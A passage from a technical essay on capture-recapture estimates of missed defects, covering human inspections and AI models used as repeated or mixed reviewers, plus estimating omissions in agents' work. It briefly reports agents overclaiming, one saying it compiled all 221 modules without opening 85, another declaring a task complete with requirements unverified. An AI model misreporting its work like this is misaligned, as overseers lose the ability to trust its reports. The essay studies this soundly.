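M0, the simplest model, had smaller errors than Mt, which is more surprising because M0 wrongly assumes that all reviewers are equally good. The difference comes from the formulas. With two reviewers, M0 squares the average length of the lists and divides by the overlap, while the Lincoln-Petersen formula multiplies the two lengths and divides by the overlap. For lists of 12 and 10 with 6 in common, M0 gives 20.2 and Lincoln-Petersen gives 20. For lists of 18 and 4 with 3 in common, M0 gives 40 and Lincoln-Petersen gives 24. Differences between reviewers therefore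 push M0's estimate up, which can cancel part of the error from heterogeneity. The two errors won't always cancel, so this is not a reason to prefer M0. In El-Emam and Laitenberger's simulation, M0 had a median error of +143% in one condition with very unequal reviewers.

The NASA reviewers worked alone and held no meetings, so conferring did not inflate the overlap between their findings. They may have overlooked the same defects because they had similar training. In the detection table, that looks the same as some defects being harder to find.

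Heterogeneity is only part of the explanation. In the simulated documents with 30 equally hard defects, Chapman's estimator was still 85% too low. The two reviewers found about three defects between them, usually with none in common, and Chapman's formula can't give a large total from such short lists. A low estimate from reviewers who found very little is therefore unreliable, even if there is no reason to think the defects differ.

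One experiment had the opposite result. In *An Experimental Evaluation of an Experience-Based Capture-Recapture Method in Software Code Inspections* (Runeson and Wohlin, 1998), reviewers inspected C programs that contained between 16 and 35 defects. According to Briand and colleagues, the maximum likelihood estimates for Mt were consistently too high, and Runeson and Wohlin attributed this to the reviewers having found nearly all the defects. An estimated total can't be lower than the number already found, so if the reviewers have found everything, the estimate can only be right or too high.

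### Correcting the estimates from experience

Wohlin and colleagues proposed a way to raise estimates that are usually too low. They sorted the defects into two groups by how many reviewers found each one, estimated each group separately and added the results. They called the sorting rules filters and based them on experience. They tested the method on an ordinary text with 38 planted spelling and grammar errors.

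The estimates were too low without a filter. A filter that separated the defects found by more than 40% of the reviewers from the rest made them more accurate, but still too low. A more extreme filter, which put the defects found by only one reviewer in their own group, made them too high.

The 40% filter splits the 20 defects in the previous section's table into 7 that three or more of the five reviewers found and 13 that only one or two found. M0 gives a total of 7 for the first group and 22 for the second, or 29 altogether, compared with about 22 without the filter.

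The filter would raise the estimate even if it had nothing to correct. If there were about 22 defects, all equally easy to find, applying the same split to the counts M0 predicts would give an estimate of about 25. This happens because the filter groups the rarely found defects together, which makes them look like a separate, harder group whether they are or not. Whether a filter improves an estimate therefore depends on whether the amount it adds happens to be about right.

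The extreme filter also has a problem with defects that were each found only once. A group of these defects has no overlap, so maximum likelihood gives no finite total for it, and any usable estimate must be based on something else. Runeson and Wohlin set the filter's parameters from experience and tested this version on the C programs. It gave significantly better estimates than maximum likelihood, and small changes in the inspection data didn't affect it much.

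Those two experiments also show why a company can't simply use somebody else's correction factor. The uncorrected estimates were too low for the text and too high for the C programs, so a factor that fixed the estimates for the text would have made those for the C programs worse.

Briand and colleagues tried a simpler correction, called calibration. If past estimates had a median relative error of −28%, they were typically 72% of the true total, so dividing a new estimate by 0.72 should correct it. To test the method fairly, they corrected each document's estimates using only the errors from the other documents.

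Briand and colleagues found that correcting the estimates for three reviewers improved the results over all the documents together, but not for individual documents. Over all the documents, the median error was close to zero, and more than half of the corrected M0 and jackknife estimates were within 20% of the true total. For individual documents, estimates that had been far too low were still well below the true total, and estimates that had been nearly right were now much too high.

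If, for example, the estimate for one document is 50% too low and the estimate for another is 5% too low, multiplying both by 1.4 makes the first 30% too low and the second 33% too high. The median error is then close to zero, but neither estimate is within 20% of the actual number of defects.

Calibration also widens the spread. Multiplying every estimate by a constant multiplies the variance by the square of that constant, so the correction does most harm where the original estimates were worst:

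| Jackknife | Variance of the relative error before | After calibration | Average increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers | 0.032 | 0.123 | 3.7 times |
| Three reviewers | 0.038 | 0.069 | 1.8 times |

Briand and colleagues conclude that this kind of calibration doesn't work for two or three reviewers. It could work only if the error were about the same for every document, and an organiser would also need evidence that the new document resembled the old ones.

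### More reviewers, natural defects and use in industry

The NASA inspections had at most eight reviewers per document. *The effect of the number of inspectors on the defect estimates* (2008) used data from 73 reviewers, enough to study in detail how many are needed to get within 5% to 20% of the true total. It also tested estimators not previously applied to inspections. Contrary to the earlier findings, it concluded that sample coverage (SC) estimators suit inspections better than the jackknife. Sample coverage is the estimated share of all detections that would be of defects already in the table. Chao's estimator for Mth, described in the previous section, also uses sample coverage.

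This weakens the case that the jackknife is always the best choice. It may still have been a good choice for the NASA documents, because an estimator that does well with dozens of reviewers may not do well with four.

*Evaluation of capture recapture models* used requirements documents that students had written for their own final projects and later built software from, so the defects occurred naturally. The estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after a second, so a fixed upward correction would have improved the first estimates but worsened the second. Like Briand and colleagues, the study found that allowing for differences between reviewers as well as between defects did not significantly improve the estimates. It also found the estimates useful for deciding whether to inspect again.

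There is much less evidence from companies. Besides the early work by Eick's group, El-Emam and Laitenberger mention a German insurance company that used the detection profile method and telecommunications projects that used capture-recapture. In 1999 they took this as a sign of growing adoption.

Five years later, Ahrefors and colleagues reviewed the first decade of research on inspections. They found that the basic theory came mostly from biostatistics and that the software research consisted mostly of evaluations, most of which recommended the jackknife. They also called for more reports of practical use and proposed an inspection process with decision points to encourage such use.

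The majority for the jackknife is weaker evidence than it seems, since the conference paper, the journal paper and the comparison with the detection profile method all drew on the same NASA inspections. Briand and colleagues advise each organisation to find out which model works in its own setting with its usual number of reviewers. That requires keeping the detection tables from past inspections and adding defects found later in testing or use. Few companies are likely to have these records when they start, so most will have to base their first estimates on results from other people's documents.

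## Using AI models as the independent reviewers

An organiser using AI models is not limited to two or three reviewers, because the same review can run ten times for a known price. A run is one complete pass by a model over the material, started with no information about other passes. The columns of the detection table can be ten runs of one model, one run each of several models, or a mixture, and the overlap between columns has a different meaning in each case.

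### What independence means for a model

Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same model with the same instructions can report different defects each time. Repeated runs suit capture-recapture better than human reviewers do in one respect, because the runs don't share findings or differ in ability. If a defect has a 30% chance of appearing in one run's report, it has a 30% chance in the next, whatever the first run found. The Mh model assumes these conditions.

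Repeated runs of a model with the same setup share the same weaknesses. If the model never recognises a certain defect with its instructions and tools, the probability of detecting it is zero in every run. The catchable population is therefore only the defects that the model would report with that setup if it ran forever.

Different models have different probabilities of detecting a given defect, so one may find defects that another can't. Using several models therefore enlarges the catchable population. They are less clearly independent, though, because models trained on similar data may miss the same defects, as similarly trained people do. The organiser can also make their reviews more alike by giving every model the same list of places to look.

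Runs also need to cover the same material, and a model's own account of what it read isn't reliable. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reported it had "enumerated and compiled" all 221 modules of a program, although it had never opened 85 of them. A log of the files each run opened is a safer record of its coverage.

The model that did the work shouldn't count as one of the reviewers. *Context Engineering* (2026), a practitioner's paper, applies the two-reviewer formula to an AI builder and an AI auditor. The auditor reported 12 findings and the builder reported none of them, so with no overlap the formula gave no estimate. The lack of overlap is unsurprising, because a builder normally fixes any defect it notices before handing over the work.

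### Ten identical scans of Pillow

The most thorough test of repeated runs comes from IBM Research. *The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner for vulnerabilities, which are defects that an attacker could exploit. The scanner uses about a thousand rules derived from vulnerabilities that other projects have already repaired. Ordinary software first lists every place in the code that matches a rule and discards the clearly harmless ones. A language model then classifies each remaining candidate as a real defect or a false alarm.

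The researchers ran this scanner ten times on an old version of Pillow, a Python image library, with OpenAI's gpt-5-mini as the model. The model received the same 8,115 candidates in every run, so any difference between the reports came from its judgement.

The scanner's ten runs produced similar numbers of findings, between 125 and 147 each and 134 on average, but the findings themselves differed from run to run. Of the 243 distinct findings across all ten reports, 56 appeared in every run and 55 in only one.

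The estimators from the earlier sections give very different answers for this table:

| Method | Estimated total | Estimated still unreported |
|---|---|---|
| M0, all findings equally detectable | 243 | 0 |
| First-order jackknife | 293 | 50 |
| Chao with the factor | 302 | 59 |
| Second-order jackknife | 320 | 77 |

Wu and colleagues calculated only Chao's estimate. It implies that about 23 findings appeared in exactly two runs, and the second-order jackknife here uses that figure.

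M0 estimates a total of 243 findings, all of them already reported, because an average run reported 55% of them. If every finding had a 55% chance of being reported in each run, all ten runs would miss a given finding only about once in 3,000 times. But M0 also predicts that about one finding should appear in only one run and fewer than one in all ten, whereas 55 appeared in only one run and 56 in all ten. With five human reviewers and 20 defects, chance could have explained a poor fit, but it can't here. The findings range from ones the model almost always reports to ones it hardly ever reports.

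Two runs would have given a much lower estimate. On average, a second run added 32 findings to the first, so two runs of 134 findings each had about 102 in common. From these figures, the Lincoln-Petersen formula gives a total of about 176, well below the 243 that ten runs reported.

### Findings that appear and disappear together

In the Pillow scans, the rows of the detection table were partly linked because the model judged candidates in small batches from the same file. The model called 509 candidates defects in some runs and harmless in others, and all of them were in 153 of the 1,345 batches. Verdicts within a batch tended to change together, with a correlation of 0.71, but there was no correlation across batches.

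A batch therefore behaves partly like a single decision. The 55 findings that appeared only once may represent far fewer than 55 separate events, just as five missing tables may reflect one missing feature. An ordinary confidence interval around 302 would therefore be too narrow.

Reporting one defect can also make a model less likely to report another. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested AI auditors on records with two planted defects. Depending on the model and task, the auditors reported exactly one of the two in 62% to 100% of cases, and both in at most a third. Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had a similar result with more defects in *Beyond Single Bugs*. They planted one to nine vulnerabilities in each file and asked models from 2024 and early 2025 to name every type present. In C files, the recall of Llama-3.3-70B fell from 94% with one vulnerability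 to 46% with nine, but in Python files, recall was sometimes higher with nine than with one.

If the model stops after reporting one defect in a file, the effect on the estimate depends on which defect it reports. Suppose 100 files contain two defects each, and every run reports one defect per file. If each run picks at random, two runs will share about 50 defects, and the formula will correctly give about 200. If every run picks the more obvious defect, two runs will share all 100, and the formula will give a total of 100, which implies that no defects were missed when 100 were.

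### What the estimate of 302 counts

Wu and colleagues chose an old version of Pillow so that they could check the scans against vulnerabilities that came to light later. There were 21:

| Stage | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Disclosed and repaired after this version | 21 |
| Never listed as candidates | 14 |
| Listed, but removed by the filter | 2 |
| Reached the model | 5 |
| Reported by at least one of the ten runs | 4 |

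The scanner had no rule for the kind of weakness in eight of the 14 vulnerabilities it never listed. Its ten runs together reported 19% of the known vulnerabilities, and a typical run reported only one, or 5%.

By Chao's estimate, the ten runs had reported 80% of the total. This doesn't contradict the 19%, because the 302 is, as Wu and colleagues say, an estimate of how many places the model would call defective if it judged the same 8,115 candidates over and over. The 16 vulnerabilities that never reached the model could not appear in the detection table, so they did not affect the estimate. The ten runs reported four of the five that did reach the model, which is also 80%, but five cases are too few to confirm anything.

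The estimate of 302 may also be too high as a count of real defects, because the researchers didn't test the Pillow findings by running the code. They examined 2,125 of the scanner's findings from 14 other projects more closely and rejected 1,099 as harmless or impossible to exploit. Some of the findings that appeared only once in Pillow are probably false reports too, and these raise the estimate.

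So the estimate can be nearly right about how many defects the scanner can find while giving little information about how many Pillow contains. It could help someone decide whether an eleventh run is worthwhile, but not whether the library is safe.

### Agreement between runs and recall on maintainers' defects

The PROBE benchmark shows the same gap on a larger scale. Paina and colleagues asked AI agents to find 2,457 reference defects in 20 open-source projects as they stood on 1 January 2025. The projects' maintainers repaired these defects over the next 18 months.

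When a single agent was told to audit a whole project, two models each produced fewer than 100 findings across all 20 projects and found less than 1% of the reference defects. The researchers therefore divided the projects into 740 small groups of files and gave each group to a separate session. This raised recall about tenfold, but the best configuration, GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort, found only 20.8% of the reference defects.

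They ran a cheaper model, GPT-5.6 Luna, ten times at medium effort. On average, 57% of the findings in one run also appeared in another. By the two-reviewer formula, one run would therefore find about 57% of all defects. But Luna's average recall on the maintainers' defects was 7.6%.

The 57% is a share of what Luna tends to report in this set-up, including false reports, while the 7.6% is a share of what maintainers noticed and chose to repair. Neither is a share of all the defects in the code. Most of Luna's other findings were probably real, since a panel of AI models confirmed 89% of the sampled findings on which it reached a verdict. But a manager who read the 57% as recall would think the review had found more than half of the defects that would later need repair, when it had found about one in thirteen.

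The 57% is too high even as a share of the findings Luna can report. An average run had about 2,640 findings after the researchers removed duplicates. If that were 57% of the total, the total would be roughly 4,600, but the ten runs together produced 7,472.

Most of the defects that are hard for Luna to find are also hard for other models. Paina and colleagues grouped the maintainers' defects by how many of nine Luna runs had found each one, then checked how often other models found them. The other models found 87% of the defects that all nine runs had found, but only 5% of those that no run had found. Random selection within each defect type, with the same overall recall, would have found between 12% and 17% of each group.

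If nine runs had missed 2,000 defects, another model would find about five per cent of them, or 100, which could still be useful. But it would mostly find defects that Luna had already found, and the large overlap would make the combined review look more complete than it was.

The agents also reported different kinds of defects from those the maintainers repaired:

| Kind of defect | Share of maintainers' repairs | Share of agents' findings |
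|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | 9.9% | 18.5% |
| Boundary value not handled, such as an empty list | 9.1% | 13.9% |
| No branch for a supported kind of input | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Missing entry in a lookup table | 5.1% | 0.7% |
| Advertised feature not implemented | 4.7% | 2.6% |

All 14 configurations in the comparison differed from the maintainers in the same direction on each of these rows, so choosing a different model from the list would not have corrected the imbalance.

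The last three rows are omissions, and agents reported relatively few of them. Agents did report many unhandled empty lists, which are also omissions. This is probably because a reader can tell from the code alone that it would fail on an empty list, but not that a table entry is missing.

Defect type explains only part of the difference. Within a single type, two Luna runs typically overlapped about six times as much with each other as with the maintainers' repairs. The maintainers' defects also more often needed a particular environment to show up (10.8% against 4.7%) or a person looking at the output (3.8% against 0.7%). A model that only reads code has little chance of finding such defects, however often it runs.

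### A total that may not exist

All the estimators assume that there is a total to estimate. Paina and colleagues tested whether this is true of the findings an AI model can report. They counted how many findings appeared in exactly one of Luna's ten runs, in exactly two, and so on, then fitted three statistical models to the counts.

The simplest model gives every finding the same chance of being reported. It implies a pool of 7,577 findings, only 105 more than the ten runs had already reported, and it fits the data extremely badly. A second model, which has a finite pool of findings with varying chances, also fits badly. The only model the data didn't rule out is a stable-beta process, which has a core of findings that most runs report and an endless supply of rarer and rarer ones. It also fitted five runs of Meta's Muse Spark 1.3.

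Under the stable-beta model, the number of distinct findings never levels off. After many runs it grows in proportion to *r*^σ, where *r* is the number of runs and σ is about 0.29 for Luna. Each doubling of the number of runs then adds about 22%. With the published parameters, the model predicts these totals:

| Luna runs | Expected distinct findings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,640 |
| 5 | 5,680 |
| 10 | 7,470 |
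| 20 | 9,650 |
| 100 | 16,700 |

Chao's formula still gives a finite total when the supply is endless. For the counts the model predicts after ten runs, that total is about 11,000, but the same model predicts that around 30 runs would exceed it. The two results are consistent because Chao's estimate is only a lower bound, and any finite number is a lower bound on an endless supply.

The projects contain a finite number of defects, so if more runs kept producing new findings indefinitely, a growing share of the accumulated list would have to be false. Reports that appear in only one of many runs therefore deserve more careful checking, although some will be real.

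Ten runs can't prove that the supply of findings is endless, because a finite pool with a great many rare findings could produce nearly the same counts. This is Link's objection again. Either way, we can't determine from the data how many findings are left, but we can estimate how many new ones ten more runs would produce. The estimate in the table is about 2,200.

PROBE has the same difficulty with human repairs. The researchers fitted three curves to the pace at which maintainers repaired the old defects. The curves gave fairly similar predictions for the number of repairs within five years, between 5,200 and 5,900, but their predictions for the number that maintainers would ever repair ranged from 13,000 to 748,000.

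### Several models reviewing one team's code

The best evidence from different models reviewing real work is a small study of one software team. Stone (2026), in *A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer*, analysed 18 pieces of work, each reviewed separately by two to four models. The reviews came from eight model versions from five companies and led to 154 confirmed issues.

| Number of models that found the issue | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
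|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of issues | 87 | 43 | 10 | 14 |

More than half of the issues (56%) were each found by only one model. No model found more than 64% of the issues in the work it reviewed, and most found about half. Gemini 3.1 found only 15%, but four of the issues it found were missed by every other model.

These recall figures are too high because the answer key consists almost entirely of issues the models found. The 154 issues don't include any that every model missed. Chao's formula suggests there were at least 44 of those, even with the smallest correction factor, the one for two reviewers. The true total would then be at least 198, and a model with a measured recall of 60% would have found less than half of them. Stone declines to rank the models, partly because an AI model from the same family as some of the reviewers drafted many of the answer keys.

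Stone recommends using models from two or three companies, and reports that coverage rises from 33.6% with one company to 57.1% with two. These figures overstate the benefit of adding a second company, because they are percentages of all 154 issues, including those in work that a company's models never reviewed. Kimi k2.6, for example, found 47 of the 100 issues in the work it reviewed, but Stone counts this as 47 of 154, or 31%. Part of the increase therefore comes from the second company's models reviewing work that the first company's models hadn't.

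The study also can't show that different models are better than repeated runs of one model, because the team never ran the same model twice on the same code. For a typical pair of models, both found 37% of the issues that either found, which means that each found about 54% of the other's issues on average. Two runs of Luna in PROBE agreed about as much, at 57%. This comparison is only rough, because the tasks were very different and Stone counted only confirmed issues. Still, low overlap between two models doesn't by itself show that they have different blind spots, since two runs of one model can overlap just as little.

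### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this dependence more directly in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by comparing 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with known answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, but they would have agreed only a third of the time if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that the strongest models are not the most independent.

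Those models are now old, but newer work has similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

Several studies express the dependence as a number of effective votes. If *n* models judge the same items and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, they provide about as much evidence as

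*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

independent models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39, which reduces nine models to 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that even 32 models provided only about two effective votes.

The evidence is less consistent on whether choosing models from different families solves the problem. *SynthAVE* (2026), which studied labelling products for online shops, measured a correlation of 0.53 between models in the same family and 0.34 between models from different families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) predicted such a difference but found it in only one of its datasets. Changing the family, the style of the instructions or the random seed used in training did not remove the shared errors.

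These studies concern judging an answer rather than finding a defect, so their numbers may not carry over. They do give an idea of what such correlations would do to an estimate. Suppose a document has 100 defects and two models review it, each finding the same number:

| Correlation between the models | Estimate if each finds 50 | Estimate if each finds 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.34 | 75 | 42 |
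| 0.53 | 65 | 32 |

The error is larger when the models find fewer defects. If each finds 20, independent models should have only 4 in common, so a few extra shared findings change the estimate a lot. PROBE's recall figures are around this level or lower.

Shared errors do more harm when models vote than when the organiser pools their findings. In the Colombian study, a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84% of the questions, worse than the best single model at 91%. But at least one model was right on 98% of the questions. In a review, only one model needs to report a defect, provided someone then checks whether the report is true. The 98% overstates the benefit of pooling, though, because with 15 models and a few possible answers, some model will often be right by luck.

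### When mixing models helps

Adding a different model helps if it finds defects that more runs of the first model would miss. The Pillow experiment is one of the few that allow this comparison. Chang and Zhang's limit of f1 / *k*, which is 55 / 10 here, implies that a further run of gpt-5-mini should add at most about 5.5 new findings on average. Wu and colleagues also ran three newer OpenAI models once each on the same candidates, and none added more than four new findings. In effect, the other models behaved like further runs of gpt-5-mini, even though one run of GPT-5.5 cost $900 and one run of gpt-5-mini cost $161.

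This probably happened because the scanner had already selected where the models would look. On another library, wolfSSL, Wu and colleagues compared whole systems that each selected where to search, using 64 vulnerabilities disclosed later. Their scanner found 33 with gpt-5-mini. Running it with Kimi K2.5 instead and pooling the results added two. Adding the results from three other companies' systems contributed another eight, although each of those systems found fewer on its own. The systems differed in their models as well as their methods, so the gain can't be credited to methods alone, but it agrees with the Pillow result. No system found the remaining 21 vulnerabilities, four of which were in files that none of the systems could read.

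An organiser can make the same comparison on a small scale by running one model several times and a different model once. Dividing f1 from the repeated runs by the number of those runs predicts how many new findings another run of the first model would add. The organiser can compare this prediction with the number of new findings from the second model, including only confirmed findings in both f1 and the new count. If the second model adds clearly more than predicted, it finds things that the first rarely or never does, and it is worth adding. Otherwise, the money is better spent on repeating whichever model is cheaper to run.

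Running one model several times can find many more defects than running it once. In PROBE, five runs of Muse Spark 1.3 together found 26.7% of the maintainers' defects, compared with 15.9% for an average run. That was also more than the best single run of any model. However, repeated runs won't find defects that the model can't recognise. For those, a reviewer that works differently, such as an agent that runs the program and looks at its output, is more promising than a second reviewer of the same kind.

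In the study of 32 judges, panels improved when the researchers replaced some of the six most accurate models with models ranked between 15th and 32nd, because the strong ones mostly duplicated each other. This is a reason to choose a second model for a review whose findings differ from the first model's, as long as most of them turn out to be real.

A review that mixes models also needs a different detection table, with one column per model instead of one per run. Suppose model A finds the same 20 defects every time, model B finds 20, and they have 10 in common. With one column per model, the estimated total is 40, so 10 defects are still missing. If A runs twice and each run gets its own column, the 10 defects that only A finds count as found twice. Chao's formula, with the factor of 2/3 for three columns, then gives a total of about 33, with about three missing, although A's second run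 found nothing new. It is better to give each model the same number of runs and merge them into one column, just as a human team has one column in N-fold inspection. A separate table of each model's own runs can then show how many more defects further runs of that model would find.

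## Estimating the work an agent left out

Reviewers can notice missing work only if they have some idea of what should be there. That idea may come from a written list, the person who asked for the work, or general competence. Capture-recapture is useful only for omissions that reviewers can recognise from general competence.

### Three kinds of omission

In the database move described earlier, the agent might leave out any of these:

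| Kind of omission | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing from an explicit list | The request names 40 tables and the agent moved 38 | Check every item on the list |
| Inferable from the request | The new code doesn't retry when the connection drops | Have reviewers search separately, then estimate the rest |
| Known only to the requester | Finance must approve every deletion of customer records, but nobody wrote this down | Ask the requester |

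Omissions from a list don't need to be estimated, because someone can check all 40 tables and count the missing ones. An agent's report that it has finished can't replace this check. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) records that Kimi Code, a coding agent rebuilding a Python library, declared the task complete while leaving known requirements unverified.

Asking the agent about each requirement helps, but somebody still has to test the work. *SWE-Clar* (2026) compared models' answers about 512 client requirements with the results of tests on their code. Depending on the model, the code passed for 86% to 91% of the requirements the model had answered correctly, and for 34% to 68% of those it had answered incorrectly. A wrong answer is a good reason to check that part of the code more closely. But each model's code also failed between 31 and 40 requirements that the model had answered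 correctly.

The other two kinds of omission both occur in agents' work. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agent frameworks, the software that directs a model through a task, on 150 security tasks. All seven used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. In 170 confirmed cases, the code passed the available functional checks but was insecure, and the paper classed 82 of these as omissions.

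In 46 of the 82 cases, the agent had left a dangerous function call or setting in the code, where a reader could find it. In 26, the code lacked a safeguard that the agent should have inferred from the task. In nine, the code's safety depended on how somebody would later deploy it, which the task didn't specify, and the remaining case was ambiguous. So about a quarter of the 35 missing safeguards in the second and third groups depended on information outside the task. The researchers chose many of the tasks to find particular kinds of failure, so this share may not apply to other work.

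*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) defines the requirement gap as the difference between what the requester wants and what the specification contains. Checking the work against the specification can't close this gap. In the paper's experiments, AI verifiers raised some of the points deliberately left open in the specification, but none asked about an administrator's role.

An unclear requirement is easier to notice than a missing one. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), a benchmark for research plans, calls a plan ambiguous if it contains a concrete element that readers can interpret in several ways, and incomplete if a required element is missing.

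### Two reviewers and an unwritten rule

Suppose two reviewers separately search an agent's work for omissions. One lists 8 and the other 7, with 5 in common. Together they have found 10 distinct omissions, and the Lincoln-Petersen formula estimates the total as 8 × 7 / 5, or about 11. About one seems to remain, so the review looks about 90% complete.

The requester then names five more omissions. The agent wrote five routines that delete customer records, and none of them has an approval step. Finance must approve every such deletion, but staff have always asked for approval by email, so neither the request nor the old code mentions the rule. That makes 15 known omissions, or 16 in total if one inferable omission is still undetected. The reviewers had found about 62% of the 16.

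The formula may have been right about the omissions that the reviewers could notice, but it wrongly assumed that every omission was equally easy to find. The reviewers had a good chance of noticing each of the 11 inferable omissions and no chance of noticing the other five.

More reviewers with the same information would not have helped. If each has a two-thirds chance of finding any given inferable omission, these are the expected results:

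| Reviewers | Inferable omissions found, out of 11 | Missing approval steps found, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 10.6 | 0 |
| 5 | 11.0 | 0 |
| 10 | 11.0 | 0 |

With two reviewers, a log-normal interval around Chapman's estimate runs from about 10 to 17. It includes the true total of 16 only because the lists are short. With ten reviewers, almost every omission in the table would be on several lists, and the interval would narrow to values close to 11. This would make the estimate look more reliable, although it would still be five too low.

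Adding the requester as another reviewer causes a different error. Suppose the requester's list contains the five missing approval steps and four of the omissions already found. If we treat the two reviewers as one team with 10 findings, the formula gives 10 × 9 / 4, or 22.5. That implies seven or eight undetected omissions when there is only one. The requester's special knowledge reduces the overlap, just as separate assignments do. It is better to repair the omissions the requester names but leave them out of the estimate.

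The moderator could also count the five missing steps as one omission, since anyone who knew the rule would notice all of them. The estimate would then be only one too low, but the agent would still have to repair five routines.

### Omissions in the Technion experiments

Reviewers may also miss omissions because of poor instructions. Kantorowitz and colleagues discarded an experiment because nobody had told the students to look for missing content. An estimate from those students' lists would have covered the contradictions in the document but few of the omissions, and the lists alone would not have revealed this problem.

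Even students who had the right instructions missed some omissions. In one of the costume-shop experiments, the three defects that all seven teams missed (numbers 11, 14 and 17) were omissions, if the graph of results uses the appendix's numbering. The document left out any provision for online help, the contents of an invoice, and the distinction between seasonal and other stock.

This is only weak evidence that omissions were harder to find. Since 11 of the 18 defects were omissions, three chosen at random would all be omissions about one time in five. The defects that most teams found also suggest that omissions were harder to find. Five or six of the seven teams found each of defects 2, 3, 4, 6 and 13, and four of these five were contradictions. Five defects chosen at random would include at least four contradictions about one time in 20. But both patterns come from the same small experiment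 and depend on the numbering being the same.

Defects 13 and 14 are very similar omissions: the document doesn't say what an order should contain, or what an invoice should contain. Five teams noticed the problem with orders, but none noticed it with invoices. Some teams may have thought that one remark covered both, or the moderator may have credited a general remark only to defect 13.

Spotting some of the planted omissions might also require knowledge that only the requester has. A student could reasonably think that a small costume shop doesn't need online help, while the owner might consider it essential.

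AI reviewers may also have trouble with omissions, since Paina and colleagues found that agents under-reported missing branches for supported inputs.

### Comparing several attempts at one task

An organiser can also look for omissions by giving the same request to several agents. Each does the whole job without seeing the others' work, and the organiser looks for elements that only some of the results include. If two other agents added a retry for dropped connections and the delivered code has none, the missing retry is probably an omission. An agent doing the job may also discover needs that a reader would overlook, because it has to make the program work.

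The comparison produces a detection table with one row per element and one column per attempt. Suppose three attempts contain 30 different elements, of which 18 are in all three, 5 in two and 7 in only one. Chao's formula, with its factor of 2/3 for three columns, gives an estimate of 3.3 further elements that are missing from all three attempts.

But an element that only one agent included may be unnecessary. If four of these seven elements are optional extras, such as a progress bar, f1 falls from 7 to 3 and the estimate from 3.3 to 0.6. A moderator therefore has to decide which elements the task required before calculating the estimate.

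Agents can differ greatly in how much they include. In *Specification Portability Across LLM Development Agents* (2026), a specification by the agent Kiro had about 1,597 lines, and one by Gemini had about 193. The longer specification didn't consistently lead to better software, so not everything missing from the shorter one should count as an omission.

Even when the table is restricted to required elements, the estimate covers only what these agents might include. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a related method to estimate how many theorems a language model knows from the names it gives when asked repeatedly. The method suits that question because the aim is to measure the model's own knowledge, whereas a task may require things that none of the agents would think of. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies Chao's formula to items found by sampling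 from models, and likewise describes the extrapolated value as relative to the search.

Comparison can also reveal problems in the request itself. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), a model translated each of 64 requirements for a hemodialysis machine into formal logic five times. For twelve of them, the translations differed in meaning. For example, one rule covered flow rates from 0 to 200 mL/min and another covered 200 to 400, so it was unclear which applied at exactly 200. Clearer wording removed all the differences. But comparing translations can't reveal a requirement that nobody wrote down, so agreement doesn't show that the requirements are complete.

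Complete programs can reveal such gaps because they have to do something in every situation. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) tested two separately built implementations of a mobile-network protocol in situations its specification doesn't cover, such as a message that refers to an inactive session. When the programs respond differently, the gap becomes visible. But the two implementations often reached the same outcome, and comparing outcomes would have missed the gap in those cases.

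### How often separate attempts fail together

Comparing separate attempts works best when they have different defects. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do in N-version programming, in which several people or teams write the same program and the computer uses the output that most versions agree on. This method is very reliable if the versions fail independently.

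Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They gave all the students the same specification and told them not to discuss it with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs.

Six of the programs never failed, and the least reliable failed on about 1% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of them. If the programs had failed independently, there should have been only about 127 shared failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

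One of the shared faults was an omission. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This caused one program to fail on 231 inputs and another to fail on 37 of those same inputs. Comparing just these two programs would still have revealed the omission, but only if the comparison included one of the 194 inputs in a million where only one program was wrong.

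Another student forgot to set a function's result in one situation, which caused 607 failures. Knight and Leveson describe this fault as unique to that student's program, so comparing the program with other versions would have been much more likely to reveal the fault.

They suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing may remove unique faults first and leave the shared ones. The second explanation is a particular concern with AI agents, which usually test and repair their own work before delivering it. If their tests catch mostly unique faults, the remaining omissions are more likely to be ones that other agents also make.

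Supporters of N-version programming criticised Knight and Leveson's experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* describes it as a test of one hypothesis, that failures are statistically independent. Knight and Leveson had also written in the original paper that their result didn't mean N-version programming never works.

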